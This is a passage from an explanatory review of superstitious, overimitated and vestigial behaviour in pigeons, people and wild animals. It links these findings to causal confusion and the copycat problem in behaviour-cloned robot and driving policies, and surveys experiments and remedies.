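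Gomes-Ng and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 with six pigeons and three events: a light going off, three seconds of food and three seconds of darkness. The birds were best at telling whether they had caused the event when the light went off, worse after darkness and worst after food. Extra training didn't remove these differences. One possible reason is that eating disrupts the memory of what came just before. Killeen's high accuracy therefore came from a relatively easy case, the light going off, whereas Skinner's experiment used food, the hardest of the three events for pigeons to judge.

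### What remains of Skinner's claim

Pigeons that receive food on a timer develop regular, repetitive movements that have no effect on its delivery. Deliberate rewards and penalties can modify these movements to some extent. The evidence does not support the claim that a pigeon initially adopts a particular movement because it happened to coincide with food.

Coincidence doesn't reliably maintain old habits either. Ingvarsson and Fernandez review experiments in which pigeons first earned food by pecking a key and then received it for free. In many, the birds pecked less and less, often almost stopping. In a 1987 experiment by Ono, only 3 of 20 students developed consistent superstitious behavior when given three levers that had no effect. Therapists also give rewards on a timer to reduce problem behavior, which would be risky if accidental reinforcement were common. Ingvarsson and Fernandez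 know of no study in which patients developed superstitious habits as a result.

By the first section's definitions, the pigeons' circling may be closer to a vestigial behavior than a superstitious one, although the species still needs it outside the cage. Its contribution Δ is zero in the cage but probably positive in a field of scattered seed, where a circling pigeon has a good chance of finding some.

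### Copying steps that visibly do nothing

These pigeons had no demonstrator to copy, but psychologists usually study the copying of useless actions by having an adult retrieve a reward from a puzzle box, using both necessary and unnecessary steps, and then letting the observer try. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten did this in 2005 with young chimpanzees and with children aged three and four. The adult first poked a stick into a hole in the top of the box, where a false ceiling kept it from reaching the reward, and then used the stick to get the reward out through another opening.

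Some participants had an opaque box and others a transparent one, which let them see that the first step achieved nothing. The chimpanzees copied the useless step on the opaque box but mostly omitted it on the transparent one, switching from imitation to emulation once they could see how the box worked. The children copied the step on both boxes.

Derek Lyons and colleagues named this behavior overimitation in 2007. They found that children copied useless steps even under time pressure and when left alone after the session. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021) notes that later studies found overimitation in adults and in several cultures, but not in other primates.

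A laboratory may encourage copying, however, because someone who watches an experimenter carefully perform a pointless action could reasonably conclude that the task is to repeat it. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, avoided this problem by placing a transparent puzzle box among the public games at Edinburgh Zoo. An experimenter posing as a visitor waited until a real visitor was using the next game, less than a metre away. She slid a bolt off the top of the box and struck the false ceiling with a tool, neither of which helped. She then opened a door at the front, used the tool to pull out a laminated note, laughed as she read it, put everything back and moved on.

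Of the 100 visitors who saw this and then retrieved the note themselves, 84 copied at least part of the useless sequence, compared with 18 of 121 visitors who had seen no demonstration. A majority of each age group (young children, older children and adults) copied every useless step, and the amount of copying did not differ significantly with age. The experimenter sometimes pushed the bolt and sometimes dragged it, and 78 of the 84 visitors who removed it used the method they had seen. None of the participants had realized they were in an experiment.

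Whiten and colleagues did not assign visitors entirely at random. Visitors who reached the box before the demonstration could begin joined the comparison group, and they may have been more independent than the rest. The study also excluded anyone who failed to get the note. Neither choice seems likely to explain a difference as large as the one between 84 percent and 15 percent.

Other tasks produce less copying, so the zoo's figure is not a general rate of overimitation. Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, estimated that about 60 percent of overimitation studies had used Horner and Whiten's puzzle box. They instead gave French and Serbian children aged 5 to 12 a jar holding a small bucket, which a child could lift out by bending a pipe cleaner into a hook. Some of the children who failed to work this out then watched an adult circle the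 jar with string, which did nothing, before making the hook. About a third of those who watched copied the string step.

### Why people copy useless steps

One explanation is that people wrongly believe the unneeded steps help cause the result. Lyons and colleagues proposed that children automatically treat any deliberate action by an adult as necessary. Whiten and others favor a milder version, in which people copy everything at first and drop unneeded steps as they gain experience. Other researchers argue that people know the steps do nothing and copy them for social reasons, such as wanting to be like the demonstrator.

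A third possibility is norm learning, in which children take the steps to be the proper way to do the task. Experiments by Ben Kenward and others support it. Preschool children often protested when a puppet skipped the useless steps, even if the puppet still obtained the reward. The puppet's success should have corrected any belief that the steps were necessary, so the children were apparently enforcing a rule.

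The zoo study makes the social explanation less plausible in at least some settings, because the demonstrator was a stranger who taught nothing and walked away. Whiten and colleagues conclude that visitors treated her actions as information about how the box worked. They add that fully automatic copying is hard to reconcile with the finding that 16 people copied none of the useless steps. The study didn't measure what visitors believed, so it doesn't rule out that they assumed the game had a proper procedure.

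Schleihauf and Hoehl came closest to separating the explanations, with an experiment on 89 children, most of them five years old. Each child in the two main groups first saw one adult tear up another's drawing, while a third adult comforted the victim and offered a new picture. Then either the unkind or the kind adult performed four useless actions (clapping, pushing a lever, tapping a rod against her palm and pressing a button) before taking a marble from a transparent box. The child had a turn alone, watched the other adult take out a marble using only the rod, and then had another turn. A baseline group saw no demonstration and had one turn.

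| Group | Useless actions per child, first turn | After the efficient demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Unkind adult showed the useless actions | 1.61 | 0.97 |
| Kind adult showed the useless actions | 2.14 | 1.21 |
| No demonstration | 0.60 | not applicable |

If children copied mainly to be like someone they liked, they should have copied the unkind adult much less. On the first turn, both groups copied clearly more than the baseline, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. This counts against liking the demonstrator as the main motive, at least at first. Copying fell in both groups once the children had seen the shorter method. That drop does less to separate causal belief from norm learning, because the second adult showed both that the extra steps were unnecessary and that people were free to omit them.

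Schleihauf and Hoehl predicted that children would initially copy without much thought, and that social motives would matter once the children knew of an alternative. On the second turn, only the children whose kind demonstrator had used the extra steps still performed more of them than the baseline group. But a direct test found no significant difference in how much the two groups' copying declined, so the social part of the theory remains uncertain.

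The type of action also seemed to matter. The study's statistical model estimated a 56 percent chance of copying for actions that touched the box and a 10 percent chance for clapping and tapping. A causal account predicts such a gap, because a button on the box looks as if it could do something. But half the children in the baseline group pushed the lever without having seen anyone do it. On the first turn, a demonstration raised the rate by about 7 percentage points for the lever, 63 for the button, 16 for clapping and 38 for tapping. The average increase was 35 points for actions on the box and 27 for the others, a much smaller gap than in the model's estimates.

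Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues (2021), in *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, tested causal belief in another way. They gave the hook task to 131 children aged nine and ten. Children copied a useless action more often when the demonstrator used the same tool for the useless and the useful step, and also when the children had already failed to solve the task themselves. Whether the demonstrator smiled made no difference. Both increases fit the idea that people copy what they think might work. However, the useless action differed between the tool conditions (a loop in the pipe cleaner in one, string around the bottle in the other), and children who failed at first may differ from the rest in other ways.

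These experiments suggest that people often copy steps at first because the steps might matter, and that norms can keep them copying after they learn that the steps don't matter. The relative influence of these two reasons probably varies with the task and who is watching.

### Superstition passed from person to person

Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues (2018), in *Behavior and illusions*, combined free rewards with copying. Participants saw a colored rectangle on a computer screen. Points arrived at unpredictable times while the rectangle was one color and never while it was another. Clicking the rectangle never affected the points.

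Ten people worked alone for three sessions and were told to find out what they had to do to earn points. Their median rate of clicking fell from 20.0 in the first session to 13.5 in the third, and their median estimate of their own control, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 5 to 0. By the third session, two people had stopped clicking and three had nearly stopped, but the other five were still clicking regularly, one of them at about 17 times the median rate.

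Another 28 people took part in four chains. The first participant in each chain watched a confederate, who clicked only while the rectangle was the color that went with points. The participant then took over while the next person watched, and so on. In two chains of six people, the colors kept their meaning throughout, and 11 of the 12 participants clicked only during the color with points, as the confederate had. In two chains of eight, the colors changed with each replacement, and everyone clicked during both colors.

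People in the chains clicked more than the solo participants had in their first session, and the rate tended to rise from one person to the next. Benvenuti and colleagues conclude that social learning can maintain a superstition that would otherwise fade. One weakness of the comparison is that solo participants clicked less as they gained experience over three sessions, while each person in a chain had only one session. The habit may have lasted partly because a newcomer replaced each participant before experience could weaken it. A chain in which everyone stayed for three sessions would test this. The groups also differed in session length, and participants in one chain could give instructions.

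### From people to cloned policies

We can't infer from these experiments how often robots copy useless actions. The 84 percent at the zoo describes people's choices about an unfamiliar box, and the competing explanations involve beliefs and motives, which aren't part of the cloning loss. A jar robot trained only by cloning would copy the taps even if the lid were transparent. If a robot skipped steps that visibly did nothing, as the chimpanzees did, that ability would have to come from something other than the loss, such as earlier training on other tasks.

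The experimental designs are more useful. In the marble experiment, half the children pushed the lever without seeing a demonstration, so a test of copying needs a baseline. For the jar robot, the baseline could be the second policy from the first section, trained without taps. Only the difference between the two policies' tapping rates would count as copying.

Engineers can also adapt Timberlake and Lucas's comparison between birds by training the same network on reward several times, with a different random seed each time. Useless habits created by lucky rewards should differ between runs, while a habit that appears in every run more likely comes from something the runs share, such as the demonstrations, the starting network or the task.

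A chain of policies, each cloned from the one before, would correspond to the chains of people. If the original demonstrator taps 70 percent of jars, and each policy learns from 200 recordings of its predecessor and exactly reproduces the tapping rate in them, the expected rate stays at 70 percent in every generation. Chance alone would typically move the actual rate about 3 percentage points from 70 after one generation and about 10 points after ten. Unlike the people who worked alone at the computer, these policies would have no experience of their own to learn from, so they could not discover that the taps do nothing.

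## Behaviors that outlast their use in evolution

The clearest examples of vestigial behavior come from biology, because biologists can sometimes date the change that made a behavior useless. For example, when people have introduced a bird to an island without its natural enemies, biologists can later compare its descendants with relatives that still face those enemies. Through such comparisons, they have found useless behaviors that lasted hundreds of thousands of years and others that almost disappeared within a decade.

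### Relaxed and reversed selection

Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022) review the published cases in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*. They define a vestigial behavior as one that natural selection once maintained but that no longer gives the animal a net benefit in survival or reproduction. A behavior can qualify even if it hasn't weakened, or if the animal could still perform it but never meets the trigger. This definition is slightly broader than the one in the first section because it includes behaviors that now do harm, so the contribution Δ can be zero or negative.

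How long a behavior lasts depends heavily on whether its net effect on fitness is zero or negative. Under relaxed selection, the pressure that maintained a trait has gone, and the trait does little or no harm. Mutations that damage it may slowly accumulate because they are no longer a disadvantage, but selection does not remove it. Under reversed selection, the trait has become harmful, and animals with less of it leave more offspring. Reversed selection may give way to relaxed selection once it has made a harmful behavior so rare or weak that the remaining harm hardly matters.

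Rayner and colleagues report that in insects and other arthropods that have switched to reproducing without sex, male sexual traits tend to last much longer than female ones. A female that still courts and mates wastes energy she could use for offspring, so selection acts against her sexual behavior (reversed selection). The occasional male fathers few or no young whatever he does, so his courtship is under relaxed selection.

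### Squirrels, guppies, crickets and weavers

California ground squirrels throw loose soil at snakes and can tell one kind of snake from another. Some populations have lived without dangerous snakes for an estimated 70,000 to 300,000 years, yet all their snake defenses persist to some degree. These squirrels are even wary of sticks that look a little like snakes, but their resistance to venom has declined. Coss, Geisler and Newmann (2025), in *Sex Differences in Children's Motivation and Action Patterns for Climbing*, trace the snakes' absence to the ice ages, when squirrels stayed in places too cold for snakes, though the dates are reconstructed because nobody observed the change.

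Biologists moved guppies in Trinidad from a stream with many predators to one with few. Over the next 16 years, or about 50 generations, the males became brighter and the females' reproduction changed, but the fish kept schooling as tightly as before. Biologists had expected schooling to decline because, although it protects guppies from predators, it also makes a patch of food harder to defend. It did decline in another transplanted population, after about 100 generations. In the first population, schooling may still have been of some use, since the new stream had some predators.

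Male field crickets in Hawaii sing by rubbing their wings together. The song attracts females, but also a fly whose larvae kill the singer. According to *Responses of intended and unintended receivers to a novel sexual signal*, a mutation that flattens the sound-producing parts of the wing spread on the island of Kauai in fewer than 20 generations and left more than 95 percent of males silent. Silent males still make the singing movements. Rayner and colleagues count at least five genetically distinct types of silent male, and all of them do this. In some populations the males put as much effort into them after about 50 generations as before, although the movements use energy and produce no audible song.

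The village weaver, an African bird, throws foreign eggs out of its nest, which protects it from cuckoos. People brought weavers to the Caribbean island of Hispaniola in the 18th century. No cuckoos there laid in weavers' nests, but the birds continued to reject foreign eggs for at least 100 to 200 years. Meanwhile, their own eggs lost the distinctive coloring that had made foreign eggs easy to spot, so the birds became worse at recognizing them. It is unclear how long the behavior would have lasted without a use, because the shiny cowbird, which also lays in other species' nests, reached the island in the late 20th century. In some other species, egg rejection seems to have lasted up to 3 million years without a use.

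Fifty generations is a short time for selection to remove a common trait, which makes the guppy and cricket cases less surprising. Suppose 99 percent of a population has a behavior that reduces the number of offspring, and every offspring behaves like its parent. If the reduction is 1 percent, 98.4 percent of the population will still have the behavior after 50 generations. If it is 10 percent, the share falls to about 34 percent. The two cases therefore suggest that the behavior reduced the number of offspring only modestly, or that few animals without it were available for selection to favor. Both can be explained without assuming that behavior is specially protected from selection. Selection for a change in the guppies' color was stronger because, as Blumstein (2009) notes, females prefer bright males when predators are absent.

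### Why behavior might last longer than anatomy

In all four cases a physical trait changed faster than the behavior that went with it. Rayner and colleagues suggest several reasons.

Many behaviors appear only in certain situations. A squirrel that never meets a snake never throws soil at one, so its snake defenses take almost no time or energy. But an animal has to grow and maintain a physical defense, such as armor, even if it never needs it.

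A behavior that has lost its use may also persist because it shares nerve cells with one that is still useful. A cricket's singing movements come from a central pattern generator, a network of nerve cells that produces a rhythm, and such networks often serve several behaviors. In crustaceans, for instance, chewing and swallowing rely on some of the same nerve cells. A mutation that stopped a silent cricket from making singing movements might well damage a movement it still needs.

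Losing a body part sometimes also removes the main selection pressure against the behavior that used it. Once the cricket's wing no longer makes a sound, the fly can't hear the male, so the wing movement is selected against only because it uses energy. Similarly, a rattlesnake on the Mexican island of Santa Catalina has only a vestigial rattle but still shakes its tail when a person comes near.

Selection can change a behavior only if animals differ in it for genetic reasons, and much of the variation in behavior comes from experience and circumstances. Strong past selection or a very small founding population may also have left little genetic variation. Père David's deer still groom themselves in a pattern suited to removing ticks after about 800 years in captivity, but all of today's deer descend from 18 animals, so they may have had too little genetic variation for the pattern to change.

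These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them genetically in most of the cases. Rayner and colleagues note that the general pattern of behavior outlasting anatomy "has not been subject to quantitative analysis". Their examples are a selection from the literature, and biologists are more likely to notice a behavior that survives without a purpose than one that disappeared. A fair test would start from a list of environmental changes and measure both behavior and anatomy after each, without knowing in advance which had persisted.

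A counterexample comes from water fleas. Some of them change how they respond to light when they detect chemicals from fish, which helps them avoid being eaten. Biologists revived dormant eggs from sediment laid down before, during and after a period of heavy fish predation. The response appeared in none of 10 genetic lines from before the period, 6 of 10 from during it, and 1 of 10 from ten years afterwards. This behavior appears only when there are signs of fish, so by the first explanation it should have been well protected. Ten lines per period is a small sample, but the drop from six to one suggests that such protection can be weak.

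A vestigial behavior can also become useful again. Threespine sticklebacks that colonized freshwater lakes with few predators lost much of their armor but kept many of their defensive responses. When people introduced trout to one lake, the sticklebacks developed stronger responses. In another lake, the loss of armor contributed to the population's extinction after pike arrived. Whether the sticklebacks' responses count as useless depends on which situations are included, as with the jar robot's taps and the occasional stuck lid. Responses that do nothing during a century without predators may save the population over a longer period.

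### The multipredator hypothesis

Blumstein (2006), in *The Multipredator Hypothesis and the Evolutionary Persistence of Antipredator Behavior*, offers a more specific explanation for why animals keep defenses against predators that have gone. Most prey species have several predators. Blumstein proposes that their defenses form a package, either because one gene affects several defenses or because separate genes for them lie close together on a chromosome and tend to be inherited together. If so, a single remaining predator may be enough to maintain the whole package, including defenses against absent predators.

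By this account, the squirrels kept their snake defenses because hawks and carnivorous mammals still hunted them. That would be striking, because squirrels flee to their burrows from birds and mammals but approach and investigate snakes.

Blumstein's main evidence comes from Australian marsupials. Kangaroos and tammar wallabies normally spend less time looking out for danger when they feed in larger groups. On Kangaroo Island, western grey kangaroos that had been free of all predators for about 9,500 years no longer showed this pattern. Tammar wallabies there still faced birds of prey and kept it. Tammar wallabies in New Zealand lost the pattern, along with some of their ability to recognize predators, after as little as 130 years without predators. However, Blumstein cites a later finding that living on an island may affect the pattern more than predators do.

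The hypothesis has an important exception for defenses that use a lot of resources. An animal that freezes for a few minutes at a false alarm loses a little feeding time, whereas body armor uses resources that could go into offspring. Selection should separate a defense like armor from the package and remove it. In a computer simulation modeled on kangaroos and wallabies, how much an animal gave up to escape had more effect on which defenses survived than whether predators were present.

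*What Need for Speed?* (Semegen, Fornberg and colleagues, 2025) partly supports the hypothesis. Semegen and colleagues timed 526 wall lizards from 22 sites in Greece, nearly all of them islands, on a small racetrack. Lizards that lived alongside cats or stone martens, which chase their prey, ran on average 32 percent faster than lizards from islands with no predators. Lizards that lived only with other predators, such as snakes, rats or birds of prey, ran at intermediate speeds. Semegen and colleagues conclude that any predator helps to maintain speed. But if one predator were enough to preserve all of the prey's defences, the intermediate group should have been as fast as the lizards that lived with cats. The number of predator types on an island also predicted speed poorly.

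Sprinting is a hard test of the hypothesis, because fast muscles take a lot of energy to maintain and the hypothesis makes an exception for such traits. Sprinting also depends on anatomy as well as behavior. Only three of the islands had no predators. Islands with few predators tend to be small, so inbreeding might also have slowed the lizards.

Harrison, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti‐predator traits*, found a sharper contrast in the woylie, a small Australian marsupial. They studied two reserves fenced to keep out foxes and cats. One had been free of all mammalian predators for 11 years, while the other, fenced for 7 years, still had a native one, the chuditch. They compared the woylies in each reserve with woylies living outside it in the same region. They recorded, among other things, how often mothers ejected young from the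 pouch when trapped and handled by people, a last-resort response that may distract a predator while the mother escapes.

In the reserve without mammalian predators, none of 52 woylie mothers ejected their young, compared with 9 of 53 outside. The woylies in that reserve were also lighter and less agitated when handled. In the reserve with chuditch, 2 of 23 mothers ejected their young, compared with 6 of 78 outside, and woylies inside and outside were about equally agitated.

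Harrison and colleagues suggest that the chuditch preserved a general set of defenses in the woylies, as the multipredator hypothesis predicts. But birds of prey and large reptiles could still hunt woylies in both reserves, and those predators did not preserve the defenses in the first reserve. A predator may therefore preserve defenses only against predators similar to it, which would make the hypothesis less able to explain the squirrels. Other explanations remain possible because there were only two reserves, which also differed in size and age. Eleven years is also short enough that the animals may have changed through experience rather than evolution.

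### When selection favors a useless response

According to the multipredator hypothesis, a useless response can survive because it is tied to useful ones. *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour* (Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko, 2009) shows that natural selection can also favor a response to a signal that has never meant anything.

Their model starts with one signal. An animal hears the grass rustle, and with probability *p* a predator is the cause. Hiding costs *c*, in lost feeding time for example, whether or not there is a predator. If there is one, hiding saves the animal *b*. Ignoring the rustle provides the baseline of zero, and the average gain from hiding is *pb* − *c*. Selection therefore favors hiding when

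*pb* > *c*

If *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, an animal should hide whenever *p* is above 0.1. At *p* = 0.11, 89 percent of its hiding is needless, but it is still better off than an animal that never hides. Needless hiding is most common just above the threshold, because at lower *p* the animal shouldn't hide at all, and at high *p* it is usually right to hide.

The same inequality applies to the ten-step procedure from the section on training, in which one step is necessary but the learner doesn't know which. Each step has *p* = 0.1, so a learner should keep a step it knows nothing about if the loss from a ruined job is more than ten times what skipping the step saves.

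In this first version, the rustle is sometimes a real warning. Foster and Kokko then consider animals that cannot always tell one signal from another. Suppose branches also creak in the wind, and a creak never means a predator. An animal that could always tell the two sounds apart would gain nothing by hiding from creaks. But suppose the sounds are equally common and the animal mistakes each for the other 30 percent of the time.

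Out of 100 sounds, 50 are rustles and 50 are creaks. An animal that tries to hide only from rustles hides from 35 of them, misses 15, and hides from 15 creaks by mistake, so it hides 50 times in all. An animal that hides from every sound hides 100 times. The extra 50 responses cost 50*c* and catch the 15 missed rustles, which are worth 15*pb*. Hiding from everything is therefore better when 15*pb* > 50*c*, or

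0.3 *pb* > *c*

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, this is true once *p* exceeds one third. The table shows the average gain per sound for three strategies.

| Chance that a rustle means a predator | Never hide | Try to hide only from rustles | Hide from both sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.015 | −0.050 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.025 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.150 |

At *p* = 0.5, selection favors an animal that always hides from creaks, although no creak has ever come from a predator. The animal loses *c* each time it hides from a creak, but it makes up for this because it no longer ignores real warnings by mistake.

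The result depends on the confusion rate and on how common the false signal is. If the animal confuses the sounds 10 percent of the time or less, hiding from both is never the better strategy for these values of *b* and *c*. If creaks are three times as common as rustles, *p* has to exceed 0.8 for hiding from both to be better. The calculation assumes that the animal can't learn to tell the sounds apart better. It shows that selection could produce such a response, but finding out whether it has in a particular species would require measuring *p*, *b*, *c* and the confusion rate in the wild.

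### Comparing evolution with training

Relaxed selection has a fairly close counterpart in training on reward. On average, training doesn't push a policy to drop taps that don't reduce reward, just as selection doesn't push squirrels to lose unused defenses that don't reduce fitness. Both traits can still change by chance, through random batches in training and mutation in evolution. In either process, a small disadvantage may take a long time to have much effect.

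Some of the reasons that behaviors persist in evolution also apply to learned policies. A network uses many of the same weights for different actions, so an update that weakened the taps might also disturb the grip. As with the cricket's wing, a physical change can also make a behavior less harmful. If the taps sometimes dent the lids, and engineers shorten the robot's fingers so that they no longer reach, preventing the dents also removes most of the pressure against tapping.

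Behavioral cloning is different because its loss actively maintains the taps. In evolutionary terms, this is ordinary selection, with fitness measured by resemblance to the demonstrator.

To remove a behavior, evolution also requires a population in which some animals lack it and leave more offspring than the others. Engineers usually adjust a single network directly, so new recordings without taps can weaken the habit even if the policy taps almost every time. Inbreeding and small founding populations complicate the island studies but have no direct equivalent when there is only one policy.

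Cloned policies also inherit behavior differently from animals. A squirrel that never meets a snake still passes on the genes for its snake defenses. A newly cloned policy learns only from what its demonstrator did in the recordings, so it gets no examples of a response she never had occasion to show. A fresh clone therefore lacks the protection that squirrels' defenses gain from going unused. That protection may apply to a network that engineers keep training on new tasks, because its weights can retain a response that is never needed in the new data.

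Biologists also have to infer what selection favored in the past, and they can be wrong. Some once proposed that baleen whales migrate long distances because their ancestors' feeding and wintering grounds lay closer together in smaller oceans. More recent evidence suggests that the journey helps the whales save energy. Engineers, however, can look up the loss and reward they used and retrain the policy with either changed. If they trained the policy on reward, they may have set *b* and *c* themselves. The cloning loss contains neither, so a clone's reaction to a meaningless signal does not come from weighing false alarms against missed dangers, even if the person it copied had good reason to weigh them.

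## Experiments with small cloned policies

A clone that reacts to a meaningless signal shows causal confusion. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers deliberately produced this fault in toy control tasks, video games and driving simulators. Clones that received more information often predicted the demonstrator better but performed the task worse. Researchers now have several remedies but still disagree about the cause.

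### More information, worse control

In their brake-light example, De Haan and colleagues imagine two cloned drivers. One network receives a camera image that includes the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded driver's braking well. But the dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, it would have to brake before the light could come on, so it may never start braking. The second network has to rely on seeing a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

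They explain the failure with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Some parts of the current observation, such as the pedestrian, have arrows to the driver's current action. The previous observation and action have arrows to every part of the current observation. If the driver was braking for a pedestrian a moment ago, the light is on now, and the pedestrian is probably still there, so the driver keeps braking. The light is therefore correlated with the driver's current braking, although no arrow connects them. Once the clone is driving, the light depends on the clone's actions and no longer indicates a pedestrian.

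De Haan and colleagues tested this idea on MountainCar, Hopper and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. The demonstrators were networks that had learned the tasks from reward. In the "confounded" version of each task, the observation included the previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit on the game screen. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game screen had no digit.

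All the clones predicted new demonstrations almost perfectly. In the original version, the clones' scores approached the demonstrator's as the number of recordings grew. In the confounded version, they either needed many more recordings to do as well or failed completely. In Pong, the clone that saw the digit predicted the demonstrator's moves more accurately than the clone that didn't, but scored lower.

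De Haan and colleagues also reproduce a 2019 result by Dequan Wang and colleagues, from a setting where nobody had added a misleading cue. Wang's group trained policies to imitate drivers in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, some with information about the car's recent path and others without it.

| Clone | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
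| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The clone with history predicted the recorded driver's actions better, but it drove about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. The difference in collisions is less certain because the counts varied widely.

De Haan and colleagues found that a standard analysis of recorded demonstrations could not identify the true causes of the demonstrator's actions in MountainCar. In this task, the car's position and speed cause the action, and the previous action does not. The analysis checks whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous observation and action are known. On its own, each of the three inputs shared between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the action. Given the previous observation and action, each shared less than 0.03 bits, so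 the method would wrongly reject position and speed along with the previous action. Position and speed add no information because the previous observation and action fully determine them. De Haan and colleagues conclude that finding the causes requires an intervention.

### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that the misleading cue in many reported cases is the previous action. For example, a 100-step recording might show a car waiting at a red light and driving off when the light turns green. The driver switches from brake to throttle only once, so a policy that always repeats the last action is right on 98 of 99 predictions. But when that policy drives the car, its last action at the light is always to brake, so it never drives off. Felipe Codevilla and colleagues had reported this failure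 in cloned driving policies in 2019 and named it the inertia problem.

A policy can copy its previous action even if that action is not among its inputs. Two successive camera images show how the car moved, which is often enough for a network to infer the driver's previous action. Wen and colleagues therefore expect copying when the demonstrator's actions change slowly and recent observations reveal them.

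To detect copying, they measured how well past actions alone predict the next one, since a clone that copies itself should be easier to predict. They trained a small network to predict each of a clone's recorded actions from the previous nine, then did the same for the demonstrator. In Hopper, the mean squared error was 8.60 × 10⁻³ for the demonstrator and 1.07 × 10⁻³ for the clone, about one eighth as large. The error was also lower for the clone with the other five simulated robots in the study, by a factor of about 3 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and nearly 40 for Humanoid. Clones whose actions were more predictable, relative to the demonstrator's, also tended to earn less reward.

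Predictable actions can also result from failure. Some HalfCheetah clones never started moving, and a motionless robot is easy to predict whatever is wrong with it. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, obtained stronger evidence by changing the images a clone received. They took recorded moments when a car was moving and the clone chose to keep going, then replaced the earlier images with copies of the current one, which made the car appear to be standing still. The clone now chose to stop in 41 percent of cases, although the current image was the same. Some of these stops may have been reasonable, because frozen images also make other vehicles look stationary.

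These experiments show that cloning can produce policies that depend on irrelevant cues, and how this happens. They don't show how common the fault is, because the researchers planted the cue or selected tasks where they expected trouble. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations. Wen and colleagues hid the robots' speeds, and Chuang and colleagues hid the car's, so that the clones needed a history of observations. Wang's driving result had no planted cue, but de Haan and colleagues chose it as an example of the effect. Estimating how often the fault occurs would require a sample of cloned policies that weren't chosen to demonstrate it. A history can also do more good than harm, as in Wen and colleagues' study, where it improved the clones' reward on five of the six robots even though they were copying previous actions.

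### Searching for the true causes

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a clone that can act on any subset of its inputs, and then find the best subset by trial. They represent each subset as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per input. At each training step, they choose a random string, hide every input marked 0, and give the network the string and the remaining inputs. One network thus learns a policy for every string, including the one that hides only the brake light.

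The clone then runs in the environment with different strings. A linear model estimates how much each input contributes to the total reward, and later trials more often include the inputs that seem to help. If no reward is available, the demonstrator can instead say what to do in the situations where the clone's actions vary most from string to string.

After tens of trial episodes, the confounded clones performed almost as well as the original clones on MountainCar and Hopper. Trials also helped on all three Atari games. Asking the demonstrator helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the games. The method needs either a reward or an available demonstrator. It also needs inputs that each describe a separate feature of the scene. Pixels do not, so for the games de Haan and colleagues used another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers.

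Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that the inputs don't have to be separate in this way. They applied the search to a modern robot policy that turns each image into 153,600 numbers. In their simulation, one robot arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to another arm. During training, six other cubes lay on the table in fixed positions. An ordinary clone completed 89 percent of transfers with the extra cubes present and 23 percent without them. With the extra cubes removed, the clone completed 82 percent using the best string and 48 percent using a random one, so a large part of the improvement did not depend on finding the right inputs.

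This experiment may not have involved an irrelevant cue. The extra cubes never moved during training, so they could not predict any action by themselves. The clone may have used them as landmarks for locating the red cube, or it may have performed badly because the image was unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary clone on demonstrations with one to six extra cubes in varying positions. When tested without extra cubes, it completed 91 percent of transfers, but this approach required new demonstrations.

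Another solution is to ask demonstrators what they were paying attention to, since they usually know. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which the cup always stands beside a bowl, so it may learn to reach for the spot beside the bowl. The teacher attaches markers to the relevant objects and describes the task aloud while demonstrating it. Training uses this information to filter irrelevant objects out of the images, and the trained robot needs neither markers nor descriptions. With this method, teachers needed fewer demonstrations and less time overall. A further method, covered in the section on detection, varies the starting situation to identify which inputs to mask.

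### Remedies for copying

Engineers who suspect that the previous action is the misleading cue can target it directly. In Wen and colleagues' 2020 method, the clone condenses its recent observations into a short summary and chooses an action from it. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from the same summary. Training adjusts the summary so that the clone can still imitate the expert but the adversary can't recover the previous action.

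Removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs, because the correct action is usually the same as the previous one. The adversary therefore also receives the current action. While the car waits at the light, the current action already reveals the previous one, so training does not need to remove anything from the summary. It needs to remove signs of the earlier braking only when the light turns green.

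Combined with a penalty on the amount of information in the summary, this method raised the clone's reward in Hopper from 293 to 1,086, compared with the demonstrator's 1,780. In Humanoid, the reward rose only from 565 to 671, compared with the demonstrator's 4,963. The method needs no trials in the environment, but Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement when the clone learned from images.

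A later method, from *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021), changes how much each recorded step counts in the loss. Wen, Lin and colleagues point out that training favors copying if copying has a lower loss than the policy that performs the task best. Suppose the best driving policy the network can learn disagrees with the recorded driver on 2 of the 99 steps, perhaps because glare hides the red light in two images. A policy that copies is wrong only once, when the light turns green, so it has the lower loss. If the step at the green light counts five times as much, the copying policy has a total error of 5, while the better policy still has 2.

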